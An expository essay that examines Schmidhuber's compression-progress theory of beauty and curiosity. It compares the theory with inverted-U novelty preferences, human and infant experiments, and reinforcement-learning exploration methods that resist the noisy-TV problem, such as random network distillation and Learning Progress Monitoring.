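Schmidhuber's definitions of beauty and interestingness cover only the reward that comes from learning. They exclude external rewards, such as the pleasure of a hot bath on a cold day, the appeal of a song that was playing during a first kiss, and the praise and money that artists receive. An agent's total reward can combine external rewards with those from learning, for example by adding them.

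This is a reasonable way to define a theory's subject, but compression progress can then explain only part of people's response to art. The size of that part is unclear because the theory doesn't specify how much weight people give to each kind of reward. For example, some war memorials consist of a long list of names. The names are hard to compress, and reading them teaches a visitor no general rule, yet many visitors find such memorials deeply moving. Schmidhuber could attribute this to external reward. But if every counterexample is explained this way, the theory avoids refutation only by excluding much of what people value in art.

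The theory can account for some kinds of meaning. Schmidhuber says good art can connect things the observer had never connected before, so that they take fewer bits to describe together than separately. For example, a novel might show a reader that several quarrels in their own family followed the same pattern. The reader would then need fewer bits to describe memories formed before reading the book. This is one of the theory's more attractive ideas, but nobody knows how to count the bits in such memories.

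### Ideal compression can't be computed

The length of the shortest program that produces some data is called their Kolmogorov complexity, and no program can calculate it for all data. The reward can still be calculated, because it depends only on the descriptions that the observer's own compressor finds before and after learning. An observer that can't recognise π will therefore treat its digits as noise and lose interest in them. Schmidhuber accepts this consequence, since a limited observer will always find some patterns too hard to detect.

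The reply defends the definition convincingly, but practical difficulties remain. To calculate the exact reward, the agent must run both compressors on its whole history every time it learns something. Schmidhuber proposes doing this in the background or during periods of "sleep". The reward may then arrive long after the action that earned it, which makes it harder for the controller to learn which action to repeat. He also describes mathematically optimal controllers, but the main one can't be computed, and he treats it as a standard for comparing practical systems.

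### Evidence that people enjoy compression progress

In 2008, Schmidhuber called his own evidence anecdotal. It includes viewers' reports that they enjoy his drawings, and his observation that he grinned each time he managed to juggle three balls a little longer. These observations fit the theory, but also many others. A juggler might grin because he succeeded, whether or not he had learned to predict anything better.

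The experiment Schmidhuber cites in support is about attention. In 2005, Pierre Baldi and Laurent Itti found that a measure of how much an image changes an observer's beliefs was better than certain earlier measures at predicting some patterns in where people look. The measure is close to the reward that Schmidhuber used in 1995. But people also look at things they don't enjoy, such as a car crash, so the result doesn't show that learning is pleasant or that its products seem beautiful.

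The evidence about compressibility itself is also indirect. Tang and colleagues found a slight preference for easily processed images, which fits the idea that beauty means being easy to encode, but their experiment measured how easy each image was to encode at only one moment. Compression progress is a change in that ease, so testing it requires at least two measurements from the same person.

Schmidhuber suggested testing this theory by having people try to predict sequences that contain learnable patterns and report how rewarding they find it. If he is right, the reward should be greatest when their predictions are improving fastest, and should disappear when the predictions become perfect or stop improving. He also proposed scanning their brains to find where the reward arises.

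An experimenter could measure the savings in bits by asking people for probabilities. If the probability someone gives the correct next item rises from 10% to 80%, the number of bits needed to encode it falls from 3.3 to 0.3. The experimenter would have to separate the pleasure of this progress from the pleasure of being right, and comparing learners with people who already know the rule would help. People who know the rule make more correct predictions but no progress, so the theory predicts that they will enjoy the task less. They should still find the sequence beautiful, so the experimenter should ask separately how beautiful and how interesting it seems.

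## Whether the inverted-U follows from learning progress

Schmidhuber's advice on choosing a song resembles the Wundt curve. He advises against a song the listener has just heard ten times, because it has become too predictable, and against a strange new one whose rhythm and tonality would seem arbitrary. He recommends a song familiar enough for the listener to recognise a new regularity quickly. If he is right, people may prefer moderate novelty simply because they learn most from it. A hedonic function would then be a way to estimate learning progress, the fall in an agent's prediction error over time, with little computation.

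### Deriving the curve from what a learner can learn

Learning progress is, by definition, the gap between an item and what the learner knows, multiplied by the share of that gap the learner can close. The inverted-U argument also depends on an assumption that this share falls as novelty grows, because the learner has less knowledge to build on. A near-copy leaves little to learn, and a very strange item contains a lot that the learner can't take in, so progress should be greatest somewhere in between.

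Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that novelty x equals the size of the gap, and that a learner closes a share e^(−x/5) of the gap in one session. Progress is then x·e^(−x/5), which peaks at a novelty of 5. The table compares this learner with a more able one, whose share falls half as fast with novelty, and with one who closes 30% of any gap.

| Novelty | Progress, share e^(−x/5) | Progress, share e^(−x/10) | Progress, constant share of 30% |
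|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| 15 | 0.7 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| 30 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 9.0 |

The better learner's peak is at 10 instead of 5, so people should come to prefer more novel things as they get better at learning. The learner with a constant share has no peak and should always choose the most novel item.

A falling share produces an inverted U only if it falls fast enough. Progress declines only where doubling the novelty more than halves the share. If the share were 1/(1 + x/5), for example, progress would rise towards 5 and never decline.

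The shape also depends on how the agent measures progress. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) reward an agent for the fall in the logarithm of its squared prediction error. This reward depends on the proportion of the error that learning removes. If the gap is the prediction error, the first learner in the table would earn about 3.4 at a novelty of 1, 0.9 at 5 and 0.1 at 15. The inverted U disappears, and the most familiar of the three items earns the highest reward.

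### When a rational learner prefers the middle

Psychologists have derived the inverted U from similar assumptions. Ten, Oudeyer and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious U*, reviewed seven theories of curiosity, three of which treat curiosity as a way to spend limited study time. In one of these, the value of a learner's knowledge is the sum of p × c over all items, where p is the probability of meeting an item again and c is the learner's confidence about it. The best item to study next is the one where a little more study raises this sum the most.

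Whether the item that offers the most learning progress is moderately familiar depends on the learning curve. If each hour of study closes the same proportion of the remaining gap, the learner gains most from the item they know least about. But learning can also start slowly, speed up and slow down again. For example, someone learning to read a new script makes little progress with whole words until they know some of the letters. If this S-shaped curve is logistic, the gain is proportional to c(1 − c), where c is the fraction already mastered, so it is greatest when the learner is halfway to mastery.

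Dubey and Griffiths derived an inverted U differently in *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity* (2020). They kept the steady learning curve but assumed that the items a learner has met most often are the most likely to come up again. A completely novel item then offers the most to learn, but the learner may never need it. The gain in value is proportional to −(1 − c) ln(1 − c).

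The next table writes all three gains in terms of the remaining gap, 1 − c. Only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Remaining gap | Steady learning, every item equally likely to return | S-shaped learning | Steady learning, familiar items likelier to return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Gap with the largest gain | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

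With S-shaped learning, the learner closes a smaller share of a larger gap, as the learnability argument requires. In Dubey and Griffiths's case, the learner closes the same share of every gap, and the peak comes entirely from how useful the knowledge will be. An inverted U therefore does not prove that people learn most from moderate novelty. Dubey and Griffiths thought their result would hold for any learning curve that rises with exposure, but Ten and colleagues point out that it depends partly on the curve's shape.

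*A Rational Information Gathering Account of Infant Habituation* (Karni, Mattar and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to how babies look at things. Hunter and Ames (1988) proposed that a baby's response to an object first rises and then falls as the baby sees more of it. The rise is puzzling because, on average, the baby learns less from each look than from the one before. Karni and colleagues explain the rise by multiplying this falling gain in learning by need, the number of times the baby can expect to encounter the object again.

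Their model estimates need in much the same way that a gambler might estimate the odds of an unfamiliar die. Before the first roll, each of the six faces has an estimated probability of 1 in 6. If the first five rolls are all fours, the estimate for a four rises to 6 in 11. Need therefore grows quickly at first and then levels off, while the gain keeps shrinking towards zero, so their product rises and then falls. The paper contains no new data. It explains an early preference for familiar objects, which some studies have found and others have not.

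When every item is equally likely to return, the inverted U should disappear if it comes from usefulness and remain if it comes from learnability. *On the interplay of curiosity, confidence, and importance in knowing information* (Spitzer, Janz and colleagues, 2024) describes an online experiment in which Dubey and Griffiths tested whether usefulness matters. Participants read 40 trivia questions and rated their curiosity about each answer and their confidence that they knew it. They then saw the questions again and could reveal an answer by waiting ten seconds. Finally, they had to answer ten of the 40 questions.

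Dubey and Griffiths (2017) found in *A rational analysis of curiosity* that the relationship between curiosity and confidence changed significantly with the environment. This is evidence against a fixed inverted U, since a hedonic function would give an item the same score whether or not it would be useful later. But people who know that questions will come back may want the answers to do well. Dubey and Griffiths accept this, because they count all information-seeking as curiosity, whatever motivates it. Their result is therefore less informative about what people enjoy learning for its own sake.

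### Three images on which the scores disagree

Even if moderate novelty and learning progress usually occur together, an agent can meet items that offer one without the other. Suppose an agent compares black-and-white images of 32 by 32 pixels, as Saunders and Gero's agents do, and has a hedonic function with thresholds of 8 and 14. Storing an image pixel by pixel takes 1,024 bits.

Suppose an agent that has seen only blank images receives one in which every other row is black. The image differs from its memory at 512 pixels, which gives a novelty of 22.6, so the hedonic function scores it close to zero. But the pattern is very simple, and an agent that finds it might need only 50 bits to store the image.

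Suppose the agent has stored a pattern for a long time and then notices that it consists of one 8-by-8 tile repeated 16 times. The pattern's novelty is zero before and after the discovery, so the hedonic score doesn't change. The agent can now store one tile in 64 bits and the instruction to repeat it in perhaps 50 more.

Finally, the agent receives a copy of a familiar image in which 121 randomly chosen pixels have changed colour. The copy's novelty is 11, exactly the level the agent prefers. The agent needs about 530 bits to record which pixels changed, and further study cannot reduce that number.

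| Image | Novelty | Hedonic score | Bits before learning | Bits after learning | Compression progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar stripes | 22.6 | below 0.001 | 1,024 | about 50 | about 970 |
| Familiar pattern with a hidden tile | 0 | below 0.001 | 1,024 | about 110 | about 910 |
| Familiar image with random changes | 11 | 0.905 | about 530 | about 530 | 0 |

Compression progress gives the more sensible answer in all three cases, provided that the agent can find the rules.

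One advantage of the hedonic function is that it gives a score before the agent has learned anything, whereas an agent can measure progress only after it has made some. Ten and colleagues note that even programs that predict progress in new situations extrapolate from similar situations they have already tried. An agent that has to choose among a thousand new images can't study them all first, so it could use moderate novelty as a rough guide to which are worth studying.

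Saunders and Gero defend their curve similarly, arguing that it favours images from which an agent can learn. But their agents' learning rule doesn't produce an inverted U. The best-matching unit of a self-organising map moves the same proportion of the way towards any image. If it moves a tenth of the way, the error falls by 0.5 for an image with a novelty of 5 and by 1.9 for one with a novelty of 19. Progress on a single image therefore keeps growing with novelty, as it does for the learner who always closes 30% of the gap.

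The defence makes more sense if learning from an image means becoming better at representing later ones. If a moderately novel image belongs to a family that the agent will see again, moving a unit towards it reduces the error for the whole family. A strange image that never recurs only pulls the unit away from the images it used to represent. The curve therefore favours useful learning when most very distant images are noise or isolated oddities. Whether they are depends on the images that the agents' formulas produce.

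Even where this condition holds, a fixed preferred level of novelty suits only a learner whose ability stays the same. An agent that learned reusable rules, such as symmetry, could learn from images increasingly unlike those it had seen, but its hedonic function would still give them low scores.

### Why a preference for the middle isn't enough evidence

Infants provide some of the best-known evidence for a preference for intermediate complexity. In two experiments, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012, *The Goldilocks Effect*) showed 7- and 8-month-olds sequences of events. They defined each event's complexity as the negative logarithm of its probability under an ideal-learner model. The infants were most likely to look away when complexity was very low or very high.

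Kidd and colleagues conclude that infants try to take in information at an intermediate rate. This fits the argument from learnability, but the model measured how unexpected each event was, not how much the infants learned from it. An infant with a built-in preference for moderately surprising events would behave the same way. The pattern isn't universal either. In an experiment by Addyman and Mareschal, described in *How infant-directed actions enhance infants' attention, learning, and exploration*, infants looked longer at more complex sequences. Those sequences may all have been simple enough to lie on the rising half of the curve, but that explanation would need a separate test.

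The peak does seem to move outward, as it does for the more able learner in the illustration. According to *Edge structure influences infants' and toddlers' engagement with natural scenes*, several studies have found that the highest level of complexity infants prefer increases with age. Judging by its title, *Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience* reports a similar change. But a fixed hedonic function also predicts this shift, because complex displays become less novel as infants remember more. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to measure novelty relative to what each infant already knows. The preferred novelty should stay the same if the curve is fixed and rise if the curve depends on ability.

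Music raises the same difficulty. Gold and colleagues (2019) proposed that the inverted U for musical complexity comes from learning. In Vechtomova's summary of their explanation, listeners can't learn anything from completely predictable music or find patterns in completely random music. Between these extremes, the brain can find patterns that aren't obvious, and finding them activates its reward mechanisms. The explanation is plausible, but a curve relating pleasure to complexity can't confirm it, because listeners might enjoy moderately complex music most without learning anything from it.

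Several other mechanisms produce the same curve. In one of Berlyne's theories, curiosity depends on conflict between possible answers. Someone who can't decide whether Venus or Mercury is the hottest planet feels more conflict than someone who has no idea or someone who knows. *Knowledge Gap Illustrations Spark Curiosity* explains that, in George Loewenstein's information-gap theory, people who know very little about a subject can't tell what they are missing.

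John Atkinson's theory of achievement motivation is the hardest to distinguish from learning progress. It makes motivation proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the person's estimated chance of success. The gain from S-shaped learning has the same form. A person who likes a 50% chance of success could therefore make the same choices as one who wants to learn as fast as possible. Their choices would differ on a task where the chance of success stays at 50% however long they practise.

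### Experiments that track progress directly

*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) included a task of this kind. On each turn, each of the 382 participants chose one of four families of cartoon monsters, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked, and learned whether the guess was right. In the easiest family, one visible feature varied and determined the food. In the next, a second feature also varied but was irrelevant. In the third, the food depended on two features combined, and in the fourth, it was random.

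Everyone practised 15 times with each family and then made 250 free choices. The researchers told 196 participants to learn as much as possible and prepare for a test, and gave the other 186 no learning goal. The table shows how the two groups divided their free choices.

| Monster family | Preparing for a test | No learning goal |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| One relevant and one irrelevant feature | 19.3% | 21.4% |
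| Two features combined | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Random | 36.9% | 23.4% |

Neither group preferred intermediate difficulty. People preparing for a test chose the family that nobody could learn over a third of the time, and the others favoured the easiest. Ten and colleagues did find an inverted U when they compared participants' choices with their final scores. Those who chose activities of intermediate difficulty, relative to their own experience, tended to score best. The curve therefore describes a good study strategy better than it describes most people's choices.

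Ten and colleagues then modelled each person's choices using their accuracy over the last 15 guesses in each family and the change in accuracy within those guesses. For 71% of the group preparing for a test and 74% of the other group, a model with both measures fitted better than one with either alone, even after a penalty for the extra parameter. People therefore seem to respond to progress as well as to difficulty. But the weight on progress varied widely between people and averaged slightly above zero in both groups, so progress probably attracted some participants and not others.

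About 64% of the participants who relied mainly on progress mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly sought out high error rates. Learning easily could also lead people to rely on progress, since they have more of it to respond to, and this could explain part of the difference. An experiment could check this by showing randomly chosen participants a running measure of their progress.

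The measure of progress is also noisy. If the researchers compared accuracy on the first seven of 15 guesses with accuracy on the last eight, the two would typically differ by about 26 percentage points from luck alone. Someone choosing random monsters could easily think they were improving. More guesses would reduce the error but delay the estimate, a trade-off that any agent rewarded for progress faces.

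Learning progress doesn't seem to explain all of novelty's appeal. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues let people move between environments with learnable but noisy sequences. Participants were more likely to stay where they were making more progress. When they left, their choice of the next environment depended on both expected progress and how novel the environment looked.

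Researchers also disagree about what counts as progress. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that a measure of progress should use the size of a change and ignore its direction. If a learner's accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, perhaps because the rules have changed, a signed measure of −20 points would lead the learner to leave the task, while an absolute measure of 20 would lead it to stay. Chartouny and colleagues call for new experiments to distinguish between the existing definitions.

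Recent research on effort complicates the idea that people seek the fastest progress. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* cites earlier work by Liquin and Lombrozo, who found that curiosity depends partly on whether people expect further exploration to teach them something, which supports the idea that learnability matters as well as the size of the gap. But the paper finds that expected effort doesn't affect curiosity. If people were curious about whatever offered the most progress per minute, a slower route to the same answer should make them less curious. They may instead respond to the total amount they expect to learn, and consider effort only when deciding whether to look for it.

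## Why noise attracts novelty-seeking agents, and what stops it

In Ten and colleagues' experiment, people preparing for a test spent more than a third of their free choices on monsters whose food was random. Artificial agents can make the same mistake. An agent rewarded for encountering unpredictable things may find a source of pure noise, such as a television showing static, and stay in front of it indefinitely. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

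### Why prediction error confuses ignorance with chance

Uncertainty from a lack of data is reducible (or epistemic), because more data can remove it. Uncertainty from randomness is irreducible (or aleatoric). Someone can find out what an unfamiliar light switch does by pressing it, but watching a fair coin land many times doesn't help anyone predict the next flip.

Prediction error adds the two together. If an agent predicts m for an outcome whose true average is μ and whose variance is σ², its expected squared error is

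(m − μ)² + σ²

Learning moves m towards μ and shrinks the first term, but leaves σ² unchanged.

Suppose an agent can press a switch that always turns on a light, or watch a fair coin being tossed. It records "on" and "heads" as 1, and "off" and "tails" as 0. It has never pressed the switch and has watched the coin a million times, but it predicts 0.5 for both. Its squared error is 0.25 in each case, so a reward for prediction error makes the two equally attractive. After a few presses, the error for the switch falls to zero, while the error for the coin stays at 0.25 per toss. The agent therefore abandons the switch for the coin.

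*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four causes of prediction error: too little training data, randomness, a model that lacks the information or capacity to predict well, and training that fails to find the best version of the model. Prediction error is a useful guide to exploration only when it comes from too little data. Because of a model's limits, even a source that follows a fixed rule, such as the digits of π, can be as unpredictable to it as noise.

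Hou and colleagues describe two versions of the noisy-TV problem. The television may already be on when the agent enters the room, or the agent may have a remote control and switch it on by pressing a button. The difference matters because some remedies work only if the agent cannot influence the noise.

### Curiosity in 54 environments

Despite this flaw, raw prediction error worked surprisingly well in a large test. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used it as the only reward in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. For an observation xₜ and an action aₜ, the reward was

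r = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

Here φ turns an observation into a list of features, and the network f predicts the features of the next observation. The agents received no points during training and no signal that a game had ended.

The agents' performance depended heavily on what they predicted. When they predicted raw pixels, they did badly in every environment where the researchers compared features, probably because small irrelevant details dominated the error. With features from a network with fixed random weights, they outscored a randomly acting agent in 70% of the Atari games. This rose to 75% when the network learned its features by working out which action the agent had taken.

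In Breakout, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The more bricks the ball removes in a row, the more complicated the remaining pattern becomes, so a curious agent collects points as a by-product of looking for patterns it can't predict. It also learns to stay alive, because losing its last life returns it to a wall of bricks it has seen many times.

These results partly reflect how people design games. Burda and colleagues suggest that designers are good at leading players from one new thing to the next, so seeking novelty tends to earn points. A curious agent could do worse than a random one when points had little to do with exploration, as happened in Atlantis and Ice Hockey.

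The study also included a three-dimensional maze with a television that the agent could control. Burda and colleagues used it to show that an agent that is itself a source of randomness can reward itself without making progress. The agent doesn't have to find the next corridor, because pressing a button brings up another picture it can't predict.

The experiment dates from 2018, but raw prediction error is still in use. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) compares it with other exploration rewards for simulated robot arms, where it is a reasonable choice if little in the scene is random.

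### Noise at the preferred novelty

An inverted-U score does not always stop an agent from seeking noise. Noise is usually very unlike anything in memory, so it usually falls on the low-scoring side of the curve. But its novelty depends on how the agent measures distance, and some noise is only moderately novel by that measure, so it can score well. The following is a simplified calculation, not a reported experiment.

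Suppose an agent looks at black-and-white images of 32 by 32 pixels, as Saunders and Gero's agents do, and each of the 1,024 pixels is randomly 0 or 1. The agent's best-matching unit moves a little towards each image. Since the images have nothing in common, the unit drifts towards their average, a uniform grey with 0.5 at every pixel. Every black-and-white image differs from this grey by exactly 0.5 at each pixel, so its novelty is

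√(1,024 × 0.5²) = 16

More study can't reduce this distance. If the unit started as a copy of one random image, the next random image would have a novelty of about 22.6. If the unit then moved a tenth of the way towards each new image, novelty would fall to about 17 after ten images and level off just above 16. The novelty of the same picture shown repeatedly would keep falling towards zero.

An agent whose hedonic function peaks near 16 would therefore stay interested in random images for as long as they kept coming. The agent from the earlier worked example, with a preferred novelty of 11, would give them a score of only about 0.12, but it would be vulnerable to sparser noise. If each pixel is on with probability p, the unit settles at p instead of 0.5, and the typical novelty is √(1,024 × p(1 − p)). This equals 11 when about 14% of the pixels are on. Most of these images would have a novelty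 between 10.6 and 11.4, where the score is close to its maximum.

The table shows which noise would suit each of the preferred novelties in Saunders and Gero's experiments.

| Preferred novelty | Share of pixels on |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9% |
| 6 | 3.6% |
| 11 | 14% |
| 15 | 33% |
| 19 | No such noise |

Once its memory has settled, an agent that prefers a novelty of 19 can't get it from noise of this kind, which reaches 16 at most. The agent's hedonic function would still score the densest noise at about 0.50, more than half its highest score.

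Storing whole images instead of averages wouldn't help. After a thousand fully random images, the stored image nearest to a new one would still be about 21 away. Habituation should work better, because in Merrick and Maher's agents each unit's novelty fades with use, however far the image is from the unit. Random images that keep matching the same grey unit would soon become boring, but they could become interesting again if the agent left for a while and the unit's novelty recovered.

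The calculation assumes that pixels are independent and that one unit receives all the noise, and it does not estimate how often an agent would encounter such images. But it shows that an inverted U excludes noise only when the noise's novelty happens to be far from the peak. An agent rewarded for compression progress gets no reward from any of these images, however dense they are.

### Features that the agent can control

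An agent can avoid being distracted by a television if its features leave the television out. Deepak Pathak and colleagues introduced a way to learn such features in 2017. A network sees the observations before and after an action and has to work out which action the agent took. The features it learns along the way describe what the agent affects. The reward is then the error in predicting those features:

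r = ‖φ(s′) − φ̂(s′ | s, a)‖²

where φ(s′) stands for the features of the next state and φ̂ for the prediction. Static on a distant screen doesn't help the network identify the action, so it has no reason to represent the static.

The method loses this protection when the agent holds the remote control. If a screen shows random pictures after a button press, those pictures are strong evidence that the agent pressed the button, so training encourages the network to represent them. Burda and colleagues also point out that the features may omit important things the agent can't immediately affect. For example, a guard who walks a fixed route would be easy to learn about and worth avoiding, but the features might not include him.

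### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues proposed a different solution, in which the agent predicts something that contains no randomness. They start with a neural network f that has random weights and never changes. It turns each observation x into a list of numbers that mean nothing in particular. A second network, f̂, learns to produce the same numbers for the observations the agent has met, and the reward is its error:

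r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

This method is called random network distillation. The error tends to be large for an unfamiliar observation, because the second network has not been trained on anything similar, and it shrinks with repeated visits. "Exploration by Random Network Distillation" tested this by training the second network on many images of handwritten zeros and varying numbers of another digit. Its error on new images of the other digit was smaller when it had trained on more examples of that digit.

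A coin toss shows why the fixed target helps. An agent that predicts the next observation can never tell whether it will see heads or tails. With random network distillation, the agent only needs to learn what the fixed network f outputs for a picture of heads and a picture of tails. After a few tosses it has learned both, so it no longer scores the coin as novel, even though the tosses are as unpredictable as before.

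The method did well on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player may need hundreds of correct steps to earn any points. Agents rewarded only for their own prediction error consistently found more than half of the rooms. When Burda and colleagues added the game's points to the reward, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. Most of their runs used nearly two billion frames of play.

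But a coin has only two faces, while static keeps producing pictures that the agent has never seen before. The second network has not trained on those exact pictures, so its error may stay high even though the method removes randomness from the prediction target.

The reward is also hard to interpret. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) notes that how fast it falls with repeated visits isn't well defined, because that depends on how the network learns. A designer can't infer a visit count from the reward or predict how long a room will stay interesting.

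### Disagreement and subtraction

Other methods keep the original prediction task and try to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. One of them trains several models on the same data and rewards the agent where their predictions disagree:

r = Varᵢ[fᵢ(s, a)]

Here Var is the variance of the predictions across the models f₁, f₂ and so on. If five models have been trained on enough coin tosses, they all predict about 0.5, so the variance is close to zero. For a switch that nobody has pressed, one model might predict 0.1 and another 0.8, and this higher variance gives the agent a reason to press it. Noise can still attract the agent early on, before the models have enough data for their predictions to converge. Training several models also takes more compute than training one.

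Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, use a single network with two outputs. One predicts the next state and the other estimates how much randomness to expect. The reward is the squared error minus the estimated noise:

r = ‖s′ − f(s, a)‖² − λΣ(s, a)

where Σ is the estimated variance and λ sets how much of it to subtract. For the well-studied coin, the error is 0.25 and the variance is 0.25, so with λ = 1 the reward is zero. An untried switch with an error of 0.25 and an estimated variance of 0.05 would earn 0.20.

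This method is only as good as the network's estimate of the noise. If the estimate is too high in a region that is difficult but learnable, the method subtracts the reward that should have attracted the agent there. If the estimate is too low in front of a television, the agent will keep watching until the estimate improves.

### Learning Progress Monitoring

A reward for learning progress doesn't require an explicit estimate of noise. In 1991, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement, but Burda and colleagues judged that such methods needed too much computation to scale up. In 2025, Hou and colleagues published Learning Progress Monitoring, an attempt to reduce the computation enough to use the idea with large neural networks.

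The agent has one network that predicts the next observation and another, the error model, that predicts how wrong the previous version of the first network would have been. Each time the agent acts, it calculates the logarithm of its current squared error and stores it in a short queue. Every so often it updates both networks, using the queue to train the error model. The reward is

r = (expected log error of the previous version) − (log error of the current version)

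If an update halves the squared error for some event, the reward is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the event is pure noise, updates don't reduce the error on average, so the reward is slightly positive after some observations, slightly negative after others, and about zero on average.

Hou and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, the change in the agent's beliefs about its model's parameters. They also prove that one is zero only when the other is. They call the reward "a monotone indicator" of information gain, but that is a stronger claim than they prove, because their result allows the event with the larger reward to have the smaller information gain.

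They use another theorem to justify the error model, arguing that comparing against a single earlier model could produce a negative reward even when the agent had learned something. The proof needs an earlier model that fits the new data better than the trained one. But they recommend choosing the trained model by finding the best possible fit, and in that case no earlier model can fit better. A later experiment by other researchers supports averaging better than this proof does.

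### How well it resisted noise

The simplest test used pictures of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the same picture, while a 1 was followed by a randomly chosen digit from 2 to 9. With Learning Progress Monitoring, the rewards for both events fell to zero after about 150 training steps. Mavor-Parker and colleagues' method took about 400 steps, and until then it gave different rewards for the two events, so an agent could temporarily have preferred the noise. EDT, which rewards distance from states the agent has already visited in the same episode, kept giving higher rewards for the random digits.

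MountainCar, a simulation of a car in a valley, was a harder test. Hou and colleagues divided the possible combinations of position and speed into 100 cells and counted how many the agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and replaced the agent's observation with random numbers, so it couldn't explore while producing noise. The table includes EME, a method which bases its reward on a scaled distance between states.

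| Method | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| EDT | 82.2% | 53.5% | 34.9% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Subtracting estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| EME | 89.2% | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| Controllable features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

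Learning Progress Monitoring lost the least coverage, but without noise four of the six other methods covered more. Its six-point lead over ensemble disagreement under noise could easily be luck, because each figure comes from five runs and its results varied by 14.6 percentage points around their average. The collapse of the controllable features is much clearer, and it fits the weakness described above, since the agent's own action switched on the noise.

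Hou and colleagues compared three conditions in a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit: no noise, a wall of random pixels in the middle room, and a random photograph that replaced the agent's view when it stood still. They write that their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, covered the most ground in every condition, with an average of 1,347.6 places. But according to their figure caption, EDT was best without noise, with 1,276.1, and Learning Progress Monitoring led only in the other two conditions, with 1,434.0 and 1,340.0. If 1,347.6 is the plain average over the three conditions, Learning Progress Monitoring visited about 1,268.8 places without noise, slightly fewer than EDT.

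In both the maze and MountainCar, measuring progress seems to help most when there is noise and to offer no clear advantage otherwise. That is a good reason to use the method in an unfamiliar environment, but it doesn't show that the method is always the best way to explore.

The Atari results support Learning Progress Monitoring's robustness to noise. Hou and colleagues gave the agents two extra "do nothing" actions that, in the noisy versions, showed a random photograph instead of the game. Across three games, each with and without noise, it had the best score in four of the six cases. With noise, its score fell by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and rose by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. EME had the highest score in Space Invaders without noise, but its score fell to zero with noise.

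On Montezuma's Revenge, the method started scoring within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed at least 40 million. In a small grid where a wrong step leads into lava, it did about as well as controllable features. Its computing requirements were modest because it trains two networks, whereas ensemble disagreement needs several predictive models.

### When measured improvement follows the noise

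Noise can still mislead an agent that measures improvement badly. Bhaskara and Wang (2026) showed this in *Curiosity-Critic* using a 30-by-30 grid. Each cell in one half had a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while each cell in the other half showed a new random pattern on every visit. The agent started just inside the noisy half and used a model to predict each cell's pattern from the cell's position.

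The best prediction for a random pattern is 0.5 at every pixel, which gives an error of √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07. The calculation is the same as for the random images above, but with 200 pixels instead of 1,024. The error in the other half can in principle fall to zero.

Bhaskara and Wang began with a reward for reducing the model's total error on everything it has seen. Calculating this directly would mean testing the model on its whole history after every step. They found a shortcut by adding up the improvements over the entire training run. Suppose the error on one pattern falls from 6 to 4, then to 3 and finally to 1. The improvements are 2, 1 and 2, and their sum is simply the starting error minus the final one. If the agent doesn't discount later rewards, it can therefore replace the whole series with

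r = (current error) − (error that will remain when training ends)

Individual steps receive different rewards, but the total over the run is the same. The shortcut also avoids the computation that had limited practical versions of Schmidhuber's theory to parts of the agent's history.

The agent has no access to the final error, so a small network called the critic estimates it. After each observation, the model trains on it and the critic learns to predict the remaining error. For a random pattern, the estimate rises to about 7.07 and the reward disappears. If the critic underestimates the noise, the agent keeps visiting the noisy cells, which gives the critic more data to correct its estimate. The critic's estimate came within 5% of the true noise level after 400 of 35,000 steps.

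This is closer to Mavor-Parker and colleagues' subtraction than to a direct measure of progress, but the critic estimates all the error the model is unlikely to remove, including error caused by the model's limits.

The table gives the final error on the learnable half, averaged over five runs, and the share of time the agent spent there late in training.

| Reward | Final error | Time in the learnable half |
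|---|---|---|
| Critic told the true noise level | 1.74 | 95.3% |
| Critic as a neural network | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| Critic as a lookup table | 1.91 | 32.0% |
| Random network distillation on position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| One-step improvement | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| Random network distillation on patterns | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Raw prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |

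Raw prediction error left the model about as bad on the learnable half as if it had never trained. Random network distillation did almost as badly when its input was the pattern, which was new on every visit to a noisy cell, but it did better than random movement when its input was the cell's position. The method's resistance to noise can therefore depend on which input the designer chooses.

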